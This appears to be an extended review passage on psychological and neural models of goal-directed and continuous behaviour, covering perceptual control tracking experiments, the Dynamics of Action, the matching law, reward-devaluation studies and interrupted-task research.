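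The correlation of .996 is also less impressive than it looks. Anyone who keeps the cursor near the target despite a hidden disturbance has to move the handle to cancel the disturbance, so any model that tracks well will match the person's handle movements. A stricter test is whether the model reproduces the person's errors. In that run, the participant's cursor correlated .940 with the target and .969 with the model's cursor. The model therefore captures some of the errors, leaving about half as much of the variance in the participant's cursor unexplained as assuming perfect tracking would.

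*Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (Parker, Tyson and colleagues, 2017) was a later, larger study in which 20 adults each did 45 one-minute runs over two sessions a week apart. Parker and colleagues fitted a version of the loop with a reaction delay and a damping term to each person's first 15 runs. On the next 15, the simulated cursor differed from the real one by 2.05% of the target's range, and a week later by 1.82%. Models fitted to the other participants did almost as well, at 2.11% and 1.91%. The difference was statistically significant but small, which suggests that practised people track in much the same way. Parker and colleagues had chosen a difficulty at which each person's own tracking error was below 3%, so even a model of perfect tracking would have fitted fairly well.

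### When the handle works backwards

In 1989, Richard Marken and Powers looked for a change in conditions that would make the loop fail, in an experiment Marken describes in the journal *Closed Loop*. People used a mouse to keep a cursor on a moving target, and at intervals the computer reversed the link between mouse and cursor. The reversal didn't disturb the cursor's position, so nothing on the screen showed that it had happened. A movement that had reduced the error now increased it, and the loop responded to the larger error with a faster movement in the same wrong direction. In the worked example, if the link reversed while the cursor was 0.5 cm off target, the gap would grow to about 4.5 cm within 0.4 seconds.

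The person and the model both ran away from the target in this accelerating way, for about 0.4 seconds according to Powers and half a second according to Marken. The person then regained control, but the model did not. Marken and Powers added a second level of control that reversed the direction of the first loop's response when it detected a runaway, and the model then recovered too. Marken's account illustrates the result with a sample from one person and does not include the number of subjects or a measure of fit. Because the second level was added after the model failed, it also needs separate tests.

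The shared runaway is good evidence for a fast feedback loop, because replaying a stored movement would not produce an error that amplifies itself. Marken also describes an older demonstration that suggests the same. Someone holds an arm straight out and has to lower it as soon as the experimenter gives it a brief downward push. The arm first pushes up against the experimenter before going down, apparently because a fast loop is still holding the old position.

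The recovery is harder to interpret. *Levels of Control*, an online version of the task, explains it by a "quality" control system that monitors how well the cursor loop is working, and adds that people usually need practice before they can regain control skilfully. But a device that detects a runaway, reverses one connection and then stops would also explain the recovery, and such a device is close to a TOTE unit. A person may well have both. A loop with no exit will keep correcting even when its corrections make things worse, so a designer needs to provide something outside the loop that can change it or switch it off.

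### Continuous control or many small corrections

Ongoing behaviour may consist of short movements that each finish. In *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors*, Markkula, Boer and colleagues (2018) propose that drivers steer in discrete steps. In their model, evidence that the car is not responding as predicted builds up to a threshold and triggers a brief adjustment of the wheel, about 0.4 seconds long, after which evidence starts to build up again.

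In a driving simulator, the steering wheel did not change between samples 91.1% of the time when people were keeping to a lane, and 45.8% of the time when they were driving round a tight circle. The first figure is weaker evidence that people steer in separate adjustments than it seems, because the simulator recorded the angle 60 times a second in steps of 0.1 degrees. A wheel turning steadily at 1 degree per second would show no change in five samples out of six. A comparison of models is more persuasive. The same steering rule explained the size of individual adjustments better than it explained continuous changes in the wheel's speed, though it left much unexplained in both cases. Adding the idea that drivers respond to errors in their predictions improved the fit, but not significantly.

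*De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* takes the opposite view of tracking with a mirror-reversed cursor. A linear model accounted for most participants' behaviour, which suggests continuous control. Participants could also compensate for target motion at up to about one cycle per second, which would have required at least two catch-up movements a second. That rate alone does not rule out catch-up movements, because Markkula and colleagues estimated two adjustments a second in the circle task. However, steering adjustments may take less thought than deliberately aiming again.

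This dispute matters less to the question of finishing than it might seem. If Markkula and colleagues are right, a driver steers through a series of small movements that each end, but these movements serve a maintenance goal, because the driver still has to keep the car on the road.

### Walking to a goal without a route

William Warren's theory of behavioural dynamics applies similar ideas to walking. It treats an agent and its surroundings as one changing system, and looks for rules that make orderly behaviour emerge from their interaction. In 2003, Brett Fajen and Warren had people walk through a virtual environment towards a goal or around an obstacle. People turned towards a goal more quickly if it was nearer or further to the side. They turned away from an obstacle more quickly if it was nearer or more directly ahead. Fajen and Warren described this with an equation for the walker's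 heading, φ:

φ″ = −*b*φ′ − *k*₁(φ − *g*)(e^(−*c*₁*D*) + *c*₂) + *k*₂(φ − *o*) e^(−*c*₃|φ − *o*|) e^(−*c*₄*E*)

Here *g* and *o* are the directions of the goal and the obstacle, *D* and *E* are their distances in metres, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The term −*b*φ′ damps the turn. The term with *k*₁ pulls the heading towards the goal, and the term with *k*₂ pushes it away from the obstacle. Since *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 0.4, the pull of a goal 2 metres away is almost twice that of a goal 8 metres away. The push of an obstacle halves with roughly every 0.9 metres of added distance, since *c*₄ is 0.8.

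Fajen and Warren could predict whether people would pass to the left or right of an obstacle on their way to a goal by adding the terms together. They concluded that people may choose such routes without planning them, since the route emerges as they steer. But the rooms in these experiments were simple. A rule that responds only to directions and distances can lead a walker into a dead end that they could avoid with a map.

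The equation includes the goal's direction, so the model is directed at an outcome. It describes how people steer, but it contains no test for arrival, so a separate explanation is needed for why they stop.

### Two reaches before a choice

In 2005, Paul Cisek and John Kalaska reported recordings from neurons in monkeys' dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements. A monkey saw two possible targets for a reach, and a later colour cue showed which was correct. Before the cue, the neurons as a group signalled both directions. After it, the signal for the correct target grew stronger and the other faded. These results do not fit the planning model, in which an agent should settle on an action before it prepares the movement.

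Cisek later developed this into the affordance competition hypothesis. An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer, such as a handle to grasp. The hypothesis is that the brain prepares several available actions at once, and that they compete while information about which is best keeps coming in.

The evidence has a possible flaw, because Cisek and Kalaska pooled neurons recorded on different trials. If a monkey prepared to reach left on half the trials and right on the other half, the average would show both directions even though the monkey never prepared two reaches at once. In 2018, Brian Dekleva, Konrad Kording and Lee Miller tested this by recording many premotor neurons simultaneously in a two-target task to examine single trials. The activity generally reflected one reach at a time. This result removes much of the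 support that the 2005 averages seemed to give the hypothesis, though it does not refute the hypothesis for every task or brain area.

Laboratory studies usually offer a choice between two fixed options, but an animal in a chase can move in any direction at any moment and revise its choice as it goes, and its movements change its options. In *Continuous Decisions* (2021), Seng Bum Michael Yoo, Benjamin Hayden and John Pearson suggest that control theory may suit such decisions better than economic theories of choice. In an earlier experiment from Hayden's laboratory, monkeys used a joystick to chase prey that fled across a screen, and appeared to aim at where the prey would be rather than where it was.

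The tasks in this work still have an end. A reach ends at the target, and a monkey that caught the prey got its reward. The argument for continuous decisions challenges the idea that deciding is over before acting begins.

### Is a set point a goal?

A set point is a goal under another name, so tracking is not an example of behaviour without a goal. Hans Blom, arguing from control engineering, told Powers in *Closed Loop* that Powers's reference levels were goals, and Powers replied that his theory "is about goals, too".

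A set point, however, defines a maintenance goal, so the control loop never finishes. *The Take Control Course*, a paper on group therapy based on Powers's theory, calls control an "ongoing process" and gives the example of a socially anxious person who keeps moving forwards or backwards to stay at a certain distance from others during a conversation. Even after reaching that distance, the person steps back again if someone comes closer, whereas a TOTE unit that had exited would not respond until something called it again.

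Attributing a set point to someone still needs evidence. Bourbon and Powers took the set point from the participant's average position in the practice run, but any behaviour has an average, so an average alone doesn't show that there is a set point. They tested the claim by keeping the same value when they changed the conditions, since the model could then have failed. A further test would be to ask the participant to hold the cursor a centimetre above the target, which should require changing only the set point in the model.

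The participants tracked for a minute because researchers asked them to, but the loop model doesn't explain why they started or why they turned to something else afterwards. It also fits some achievements badly. In *Closed Loop*, Blom, Powers and colleagues (1993) discuss the high jump, in which only the greatest height counts and there is nothing to hold steady.

Powers's full theory also includes behaviour that finishes. It arranges control loops in levels, and the higher loops act by changing the set points of those below. The higher levels control perceptions that include sequences and if-then programs. In Marken's example of typing the word "hello", the loops that control the fingers keep running throughout, but the sequence is complete once the typist has reached the "o". Tracking experiments test only the lower levels, so they cannot show how much of what people do is like following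 the cursor and how much is like typing the word.

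## Dividing time among activities: the Dynamics of Action

A control loop can explain how someone keeps a cursor on a target, but not why they stop and go to lunch. In *The dynamics of action*, the psychologists Atkinson and Birch (1970) assumed that an organism is always doing something, and asked why it changes from one activity to another. On this approach, asking why a student took an hour to start an essay is the same as asking why they spent that hour reading the news.

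Each activity has an action tendency, which is how strongly a person is inclined to do it at a given moment. Tendencies have inertia, an idea from earlier studies of interrupted tasks. For example, a wish to eat grows only if something stimulates it, and persists until the person satisfies it.

### How a tendency grows and levels off

An instigating force *F*, such as the smell of pizza, raises the tendency *T* to eat it. Eating lowers the tendency at a rate proportional to its strength. The constant *c*, the consummatory value, depends on the activity: Revelle (2008), in *Cues, Tendencies and Actions*, gives chocolate cake a larger *c* than peanuts. The tendency therefore changes at one of two rates:

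- d*T*/d*t* = *F* while the person is doing something else
- d*T*/d*t* = *F* − *cT* while they are eating

When the person isn't eating, the tendency to eat grows at a constant rate. During the meal it approaches *F*/*c*, where the two effects cancel. If *F* is 2 and *c* is 0.05, the limit is 40. A tendency that starts the meal at 60 falls by 1 per unit of time at first, then more slowly as it nears 40.

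No part of the model stores the number 40 or compares anything with it, although the limit looks like a set point. In *A model for personality at three levels*, Revelle and Condon point to a similar pattern in rats, which gain weight when food is free and always available, but gain less if they have to work for it or it tastes worse. A control theorist could reply that the rats' set point moves with the quality of the food, so the observation doesn't rule out set points.

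There is no end condition either. With a tendency to eat of 40, the person would keep eating forever unless another tendency became stronger.

### Two activities that swap too fast

Atkinson and Birch assumed that people always act on their strongest tendency. Suppose activity A has *F* = 2 and *c* = 0.05 and sits at its limit of 40. Activity B has *F* = 1 and *c* = 0.02, and its tendency starts at 0. B's tendency grows by 1 per unit of time, so it reaches A's level at time 40 and the person switches to B. B then grows at only 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2, while A, at rest, grows at 2, so A takes over again at once. A's growth then drops to zero and B's returns to 1, so in a simulation the person would switch at almost every time step.

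Revelle calls this "chatter". Atkinson and Birch added time lags to fix it, since the first bite of pizza doesn't satisfy much hunger. Suppose that for 10 units of time after the switch, B brings no satisfaction and A does not start growing again. B rises to 50 while A stays at 40. Then B stops growing, because 1 − 0.02 × 50 = 0, and A takes another 5 units to catch up. B now lasts for 15 units, but 10 of them are the lag. How long the activity lasts therefore depends largely on the lag the modeller chooses, though the theory was supposed to explain that duration.

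Any agent built to serve its most urgent need at each moment will have the same problem. In 1985, the biologists Alasdair Houston and Brian Sumida proposed a different remedy, in which starting an activity strengthens the tendency to continue it.

### Giving inertia to actions

Revelle's cues-tendencies-actions model, which he first proposed in 1986, does without lags by treating a tendency and the action it produces as separate quantities, both with inertia. Let *u* be the strength of the cue for an activity, *T* the tendency and *a* the strength of the action. With the connections from cue to tendency and from tendency to action set to 1, the equations are:

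- d*T*/d*t* = *u* − *ca*
- d*a*/d*t* = *T* − *ia* − (the strengths of competing actions)

The constant *i* sets how strongly performing the action weakens it. Revelle's program sets both *c* and *i* to 0.05 by default. With a cue of 4 and no competition, the action settles at 4/0.05 = 80 and the tendency at 0.05 × 80 = 4.

Suppose a competing activity has a cue of 1 and a tendency that starts at 0. Under the old rule, it would take over as soon as its tendency passed 4. In the new model, the ongoing action holds it back until its tendency passes 80, which takes 80 units of time. Once the new action begins, it suppresses the old one, which has only a weak tendency and can't return immediately. This stops the chatter, though Revelle's program also needs a rule outside the equations that resets any negative action to zero.

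The model predicts that behaviour will change even if the surroundings do not. In one of Revelle's simulations, three incompatible activities have constant cues of 4, 2 and 1, and they keep replacing one another over thousands of time steps. While one activity is under way, its tendency falls and the tendencies of the others rise. A stronger cue starts an activity sooner but does not always make it last longer. The activity with a cue of 2 lasts longer than the one with a cue of 4 because Revelle gave it a much smaller consummatory value (0.01 compared with 0.04).

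Revelle and Condon illustrate competition between activities with the newt, which mates under water but breathes at the surface. When researchers raised the oxygen content of the air, each bout of mating lasted longer. This fits the model, since a newt that needs air less urgently should mate for longer before surfacing. The result would also fit a newt that mates until a check finds its oxygen too low, so the example supports competition between activities more than it supports the model's equations.

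If the model is right, an observer who sees an agent change activity cannot conclude that it has reached a goal or the next step of a plan. In the model, some tendency is always the strongest, so an agent built this way would never be idle unless its designer made resting an activity with its own tendency.

### Trying again after failure

Atkinson had earlier proposed that the force towards a task is *p*(1 − *p*)*N*, where *p* is the person's estimate of their chance of success and *N* is their need for achievement, so the force is greatest when the estimated chance is 50%. The psychologist Edwin Locke held instead that people work harder at harder tasks. In 1976, Revelle and Edward Michaels showed that both could be right if success uses up the tendency and failure leaves it intact.

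In a simple version, *N* is 1, each attempt adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the tendency, and a success resets it to zero. When the chance of success, *p*, is 0.5, each attempt adds 0.25 and a success takes two attempts on average. When *p* is 0.2, each attempt adds only 0.16, but a success takes five attempts on average. The average tendency is the product of these two figures, which is 0.5 for the easier task and 0.8 for the harder one. Each attempt at the harder task adds less motivation, but the person carries more of it over from earlier failures.

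One of the model's more compelling predictions, according to Revelle and Condon, is that effort falls after a success and rises after a failure. They add that the opposite should happen over longer periods, because success strengthens the links between cue, tendency and action. The effect may differ between people. The Personality Project's course outline *Achievement Motivation and Test Anxiety* notes that in Bernard Weiner and Klaus Schneider's work, the effects of success and failure depended on need for achievement.

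A rise in effort after failure is weak evidence against finishable goals, since the planning model predicts it too. Someone hammering a nail has good reason to hit harder if the last blow didn't drive it in.

### Does fear only delay a task?

The theory has a separate variable for reluctance, the negaction tendency *N*. An inhibitory force *I*, such as the prospect of failing, raises *N*, and resisting the activity lowers it at a rate *rN*, so d*N*/d*t* = *I* − *rN*. People resist an activity even while doing something else, so *N* levels off at *I*/*r* whether or not the activity has started. The tendency to act has no such limit until the activity begins, so it must eventually exceed *N* if the cue stays present.

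Suppose the tendency to start an essay grows by 2 per unit of time, while the tendency to do another activity stays at 40. Without fear, the student starts the essay after 20 units. With *I* = 3 and *r* = 0.1, reluctance levels off at 30 and the student starts after about 35 units. Doubling the fear would delay the start further but not prevent it. By the time the student starts, the tendency to work on the essay will be unusually strong. Revelle and Condon compare this to a class kept silent by a fierce teacher, which erupts when the teacher leaves the room.

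Michael Humphreys and Revelle concluded in 1984 that anxiety should impair performance at the start of a task but not later. Revelle's support for the delay is a simulation, which shows only that the delay follows from the equations. A person can avoid dentists for decades, and the theory can explain this only with a further assumption, such as that the person stays away from anything that would remind them to go.

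The experimental evidence is mixed. Slade and Rush (1991), in *Achievement Motivation and the Dynamics of Task Difficulty Choices*, had students watch simulated aircraft dials and respond quickly to abnormal readings. They used questionnaires to identify 66 students whose need for achievement outranked their fear of failure and 60 with the reverse pattern. Each student chose a difficulty level 13 times, from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest), and practice runs ensured that each had about an even chance of success at level 3.

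| Choice | Need for achievement stronger | Fear of failure stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 4th | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| 10th | 3.76 | 3.53 |
| 13th | 3.59 | 3.22 |

An earlier computer simulation by Julius Kuhl and Virginia Blankenship had produced three predictions. The prediction that the less fearful group would choose harder tasks from the start failed completely. Another was that both groups would move to harder tasks, because frequent success uses up the tendency to do easy ones. Both groups did move to harder tasks, although boredom with easy tasks could produce the same change. Participants in Kuhl and Blankenship's own experiment had also done so, with nearly identical trends in the two groups (slopes of .32 and .31).

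The third prediction was that the less fearful group would move to harder tasks faster, and Slade and Rush report a statistically significant difference in that direction. But their averages show that both groups increased the difficulty of their tasks almost equally over the first four choices. The groups diverged later, when the more fearful students moved back towards easier tasks. If fear causes a delay that wears off, the groups should have differed early and then converged.

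This does not directly test delay, because every student had to do the task and could choose only its difficulty. Slade and Rush also periodically interrupted all but 18 of the 126 students with questions, so most did not work in the constant surroundings that Kuhl and Blankenship had assumed.

### Who talks in a group

Revelle extended his model from activities competing within one person to people competing for a turn to speak. Each person has a tendency to talk, and whoever is talking inhibits the rest. Revelle and Condon simulated groups of four, using stronger cues for more extraverted people. With cues of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the members talked for 17%, 21%, 28% and 34% of the time. Four introverts shared the time about equally, and so did four extraverts, but the extraverts talked about four times as intensely.

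John Antill found in 1974 that extraverts took a larger relative share of the talking in larger groups, and introverts a smaller one. Revelle reports that the model does not reproduce this when the simulated group changes size but the range of cue strengths stays the same. Revelle and Condon later cite Antill's data to support a different prediction, that extraverts dominate mixed groups, but do not mention the mismatch. Perhaps a large audience is itself a stronger cue for extraverts, or inhibits introverts more. Adding either effect to the model might correct the mismatch, but someone would have to measure the effect separately, because adjusting a cue until the model produces the right shares would not show that the explanation is correct.

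### Activities instead of responses

The behaviourist William Baum also holds that behaviour never stops, but his account does not use tendencies. In *Introduction to Molar Behaviorism and Multiscale Behavior Analysis* (2021), he takes it as an axiom that "to be alive is to behave". A rat observed for an hour is therefore behaving for the whole hour, and the scientist's job is to explain how it divides that time among its activities.

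Earlier behaviourists counted discrete responses, such as lever presses, and explained each by the reward that immediately followed. Baum objects that nobody can identify an activity from an instant. A photograph of someone holding an open book doesn't show whether they are reading, looking something up or pretending to read. He also gives the example of Tom, who declines an invitation to his son's wedding because his ex-wife will be there. No reward follows the refusal, but it makes sense as part of a longer pattern of avoiding her.

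Activities contain smaller activities. An hour of tennis consists of serving, returning, keeping score and chatting. Baum's activities can include things that finish. Driving to work is an activity that may go on for years, although each drive ends. Whether behaviour is finishable thus depends partly on the time scale at which someone describes it.

Baum credits part of this view to an experiment on choice, reported in *Time-based and count-based measurement of preference* (Baum, 1976). He rewarded rats for pressing two levers, and a reward could arrive while a rat was holding a lever down. The rats could therefore have varied the time they spent pressing independently of the number of presses. The average press stayed about the same length, though, so the two measures rose and fell together. Baum concluded that the number of presses had been a rough measure of time all along. But an experiment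 in which both measures agree can't show which is more fundamental, and a researcher who preferred counting could draw the opposite conclusion.

A better test is a case where time and response counts disagree. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which the animals responded much faster on one schedule of rewards than on the other, and the number of responses reflected the effects of reward better than time did. However, the experimenters counted all the time from the first response on one option to the next response on the other, including pauses, so a defender of Baum could say they mismeasured the activity. Baum admits that activities are hard to define outside the laboratory. Lunch with a friend, for example, may count as eating, as socialising or as rapid switching between the two.

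### Forty rewards and twenty

Baum's account rests on the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein published in 1961. In a typical experiment, a pigeon can peck at two keys, and each key delivers food for the first peck after an unpredictable interval. Herrnstein found that the share of pecks on a key tended to match the share of rewards it provided. Baum and Howard Rachlin restated the law in terms of time:

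*T*₁/(*T*₁ + *T*₂) = *r*₁/(*r*₁ + *r*₂)

Here *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the times spent on the two options, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates of reward obtained from them. If the first option yields 40 rewards an hour and the second 20, the law predicts that the animal will spend 40/60, or two thirds, of its time on the first.

The law doesn't specify the order. Forty minutes on one key followed by 20 on the other would satisfy it, and so would switching every few seconds. The Dynamics of Action addresses the order and also leads to a rule of the same form for the totals. In the chatter example, the person always acts on the higher tendency, so the two stay about level. Neither can grow forever, so each activity must take up enough time to offset the growth in its tendency. Each activity's share of time is therefore proportional to *F*/*c*, which is 40 for A and 50 for B. A gets about 44% of the time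 and B about 56%, although A has twice the instigating force. Agreement on this general form is poor evidence for the mechanism, since many different mechanisms could produce the same totals.

Strict matching also fails in some experiments. Rider, in *Concurrent fixed-interval variable-ratio schedules and the matching relation*, gave five rats a choice between a schedule based on time and one based on the number of responses. All five undermatched, meaning their behaviour was less lopsided than the rewards. They also favoured the response-based schedule more than the rewards could explain. Baum's generalised equation, *T*₁/*T*₂ = *b*(*r*₁/*r*₂)ˢ, accounts for both departures with a sensitivity *s* and a bias *b*. If the two options give 40 and 20 rewards an hour, *s* is 0.8 and there is no bias, the equation predicts about 64% of the time on the first option, compared with 67% under strict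 matching.

In Revelle and Condon's simulated conversation, talking time departs from proportional sharing in the same direction as the rats' behaviour. If talking time were proportional to cue strength, the four people would have talked for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time.

### Too many constants and no plans

For four activities, the cues-tendencies-actions model needs four tables of 16 connection strengths and four cues, or 68 adjustable numbers in all. Published simulations set most of these to zero or a shared default, but a researcher free to set them all could fit almost any sequence of behaviour. It would also be circular to infer a strong tendency to eat from someone's eating and then explain the eating by that tendency. Baum would reject tendencies even if researchers avoided this circularity, because he thinks unobservable inner causes have no place in a science of behaviour.

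Revelle and Condon answer the charge of circularity by arguing that the connection strengths should be stable traits. An extravert would be someone whose tendency to talk rises quickly in company, which should affect how soon they speak, how long they continue and how often they start again. A researcher could test this as Bourbon and Powers tested the tracking model, by estimating a person's constants in one setting and using them unchanged in another. Few psychologists have taken up such models. *It's About Time*, a paper on personality research, states that models treating time explicitly are still underused.

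Deliberate planning is harder to explain. In the three-block problem, the agent has to take C off A before it can build the tower. Moving C is not attractive in itself, so a strong tendency to have a tower does not explain why the agent starts by moving it. Learning could link the sight of a covered block to the action of clearing it, as the wiring does in Chapman's Blockhead, but this would not explain how someone works out an unfamiliar problem in their head.

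Revelle leaves such cases to future work. He suggests that reflective thought consists of internal "actions" that feed back on later actions and tendencies. If so, someone who decides in the morning to answer letters after lunch might cue themselves by remembering the decision. That could explain why they think of the letters at two o'clock, but they would still need the content of the plan to know which letter to answer first.

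## Devalued rewards and interrupted tasks: evidence that outcomes organise behaviour

The equations of the Dynamics of Action have no term for what an agent expects an activity to achieve. Psychologists who study learning have found that rats and people do take into account what an action will get them and whether they still want it. Their experiments provide the best evidence that behaviour is directed at outcomes.

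### What "goal-directed" means in learning research

Suppose someone buys a chocolate bar from the same vending machine every afternoon. If they stop liking chocolate, they should stop pressing the button. They should also stop if a fault makes the machine drop just as many bars when nobody touches it. Learning researchers call an action goal-directed if it responds to changes both in the value of its outcome and in its effect on that outcome. A habit is an action that a stimulus triggers regardless of these changes.

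Researchers measure the effect of an action as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

ΔP is 1 for a machine that delivers a bar at every press and never otherwise, and 0 for the faulty machine, where pressing does not change the chance of getting a bar.

This sense of "goal-directed" is narrower than the one Agre and Chapman had in mind for Pengi. By the learning researchers' definition, Pengi has only habits. It would keep kicking ice cubes at bees even if killing them began to lower the player's score, because nothing in its circuit records the value of killing a bee.

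### Rats that go off their food

The standard test of value comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Some of the details below come from a later account by Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. The procedure had four stages:

1. Training. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They also received a second food that arrived whatever they did.
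2. Devaluation. Rats in the experimental group ate the pellets and then fell ill from an injection of lithium chloride. After several pairings they ate fewer pellets. Rats in the control group acquired an aversion to the free food instead.
3. Test. Both groups could press the lever again, but no food arrived. The rats that had gone off the pellets pressed less than the rats that had gone off the free food.
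4. Check. Adams and Dickinson brought the food back and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn to press less by pressing the lever and tasting something disgusting. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that the lever produced pellets, and that pellets were now disgusting. Sickness alone can't explain the result, because the control rats had been ill too. In one of the two experiments, the foods also alternated within each session, so the rats had encountered both in the same place, and neither group had more reason than the other to dislike that place.

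The result favours Tolman over the stimulus-response theorists. If reward only strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, making the rats ill after a meal would leave that link as strong as before.

It doesn't follow that the rats were executing a plan. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single session with sucrose as the reward, half the rats received lithium chloride immediately. The other half received it six hours later, which was too late to spoil the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats that had received it immediately performed the second action much less than the others did, by about 1.7 standard deviations according to the published test statistic, but both groups performed the first action equally often. If the rats had simply been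 executing a two-step plan for getting sucrose, they would have performed both actions or neither.

In a second experiment, letting rats taste the devalued sucrose again before the test reduced the first action as well. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a change in an outcome's value affects the first action only after the animal has experienced the new value. Robert Rescorla had found devaluation effects without this extra tasting, though the actions he tested came closer to the reward.

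### Does practice turn goals into habits?

In 1982, Adams reported that sensitivity to devaluation can disappear with practice. Spoiling the reward reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned 500. If this happens generally, goals may explain how people learn their routines but not why they continue them.

*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes this overtraining effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. But it does not always appear in rats, some of which have remained sensitive to devaluation after about 60 days of training. The evidence from people is much weaker and rests mainly on a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. They trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training then pressed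 less for that snack, but people with three days of training did not.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to the left or right wrist. Some practised with each warning signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one of the two shock devices. Responses to its signal fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other signal, and extra practice made no significant difference.

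Two of the five attempts copied Tricomi's procedure closely. In the one at New York University, people with one day of training made about 1,900 key presses and people with three days made about 8,600. The table gives the change in presses per second from the end of training to the test.

| Training | Snack still wanted | Snack eaten to excess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
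| Three days | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |

If practice had created habits, the difference should have shrunk. It was slightly larger after three days, though not significantly so.

Later attempts to replicate Tricomi's result found that most people kept pressing for the snack they had eaten, even after one day of training. The researchers concluded that habits had already formed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds worth money, and after training told people that one of the two would now reduce their winnings. Among 107 students, those with three days of training adjusted as well as those with one, and most people in both groups behaved in a goal-directed way. The team also reanalysed the earlier data, in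 which people looked more habitual if the devaluation had worked less well on them. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and other differences between those people could explain the correlation.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the effect of the action instead of the value of the outcome. During training, pressing a key in a given second earned coins with probability 0.6, and not pressing earned nothing. During the test, not pressing earned coins with probability 0.9. This lowered ΔP, the probability of earning coins by pressing minus the probability of earning them by not pressing, from 0.6 to −0.3, so the best policy was not to press. In the first of three experiments, 50 people trained for six two-minute blocks with one symbol and 24 with another. Pressing fell from 88% of the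 available seconds to 36% for the first symbol, and from 90% to 38% for the second, so overtraining had no apparent effect. The other two experiments also found no effect of overtraining.

People varied widely around these averages, and some hardly slowed down. That is not necessarily a sign of habit, because someone who never stops pressing can't discover that doing nothing leads to a better outcome.

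People have habits outside the laboratory, and these tests may make them too easy to override. Being told that gold now costs money prompts people to think about what they are doing. When researchers force people to respond very quickly, well-practised responses reappear, even in people who adjust well when they have more time. But most people in these experiments were acting for the sake of an outcome, and they stopped when it lost its value, even after thousands of repetitions.

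### Devaluation does not test for an end

The devaluation design can distinguish goals from habits, but not finishable goals from maintenance goals. A rat may press the lever to get one pellet, which is a finishable goal, or to keep itself fed, which is a maintenance goal. In either case, it should press less if pellets become disgusting. When an experimenter devalues a snack by letting someone eat their fill, the person may want it again the next day. Either a maintenance goal or a series of finishable goals, one for each snack, would produce this behaviour.

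An experimenter can test whether a goal has an end by letting the agent succeed, or stopping it just before it succeeds, and watching what the agent does next. Psychologists in Berlin used the second method in the 1920s.

### Interrupted puzzles

The psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed in 1926 that forming an intention creates an inner tension that lasts until the person fulfils it. Two of his students tested this idea by interrupting people during tasks. Bluma Zeigarnik gave people around 20 short tasks, interrupted half of them, and then asked which tasks they remembered. She reported in 1927 that they recalled more of the interrupted ones, which is now called the Zeigarnik effect. Maria Ovsiankina gave people an opportunity to return to interrupted tasks without asking them to. She reported in 1928 that they usually did, which is called the Ovsiankina effect.

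The second finding bears more directly on finishable goals. If an experimenter interrupts someone whose goal is to build a toy house, that person has a reason to return to it, because the half-built house does not yet meet the test for being finished. They would have no special reason to return if they were just moving from one activity to the next, with nothing to complete.

Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, pooled the results of 59 publications on the two effects. The averages below include the original studies.

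| Measure | Original study | Average | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted tasks recalled, divided by completed tasks recalled | 1.61 | 0.99 | 38 |
| Interrupted tasks as a share of all tasks recalled | 61% | 49% | 14 |
| Memory advantage in standard deviations (*d*z) | not given | 0.15 | 8 |
| Resumption rate | 91% | 67% | 21 |

On average, people remember interrupted and completed tasks about equally well. The effect size is small (0.15) and comes from only eight publications. If individual differences in recall followed a bell curve, about 56% of people would remember more of the interrupted tasks than of the completed ones.

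Zeigarnik's main figure was 1.9, higher than 1.61, because she calculated a ratio for each person and then averaged the ratios. This method exaggerates the effect. If one person recalls eight interrupted and four completed tasks, and another recalls four interrupted and eight completed, their ratios are 2 and 0.5. The average is 1.25, although together they recalled 12 of each.

Ghibellini and Meier suggest that Zeigarnik found a large effect because professors had more authority in the 1920s and her participants took the tasks more seriously, but their own averages give this little support. When experimenters presented the tasks as a measure of ability, the ratio was 0.88, lower than the 1.07 in deliberately relaxed conditions. But a 1953 study found a ratio of 1.24 under pressure among people with a high need for achievement, so the explanation could still hold for a selected group.

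Resumption has held up better, but the average resumption rate of 67% is hard to interpret. Ghibellini and Meier describe it as well above a chance rate of 50%, but there is no reason to think that people would return to a task half the time by chance. The right baseline would be how often people take up a similar task that they have already finished or never started, and the studies differ too much to supply one. Ghibellini and Meier advise treating the figure as indicative. One online study of the puzzle game Bejeweled contributes 875 of the roughly 3,200 participants, though leaving it out lowers the average only to 64%.

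People may also return to a task because they enjoy it. In a 1986 study by Johnmarshall Reeve and colleagues, people continued to show interest in puzzles after completing them, so their interest can't have been only a wish to finish. Inertia of action tendencies could also explain why people return. If the tendency to do a puzzle stays strong after an interruption, the person will go back to it even if nothing in the model represents a finished puzzle.

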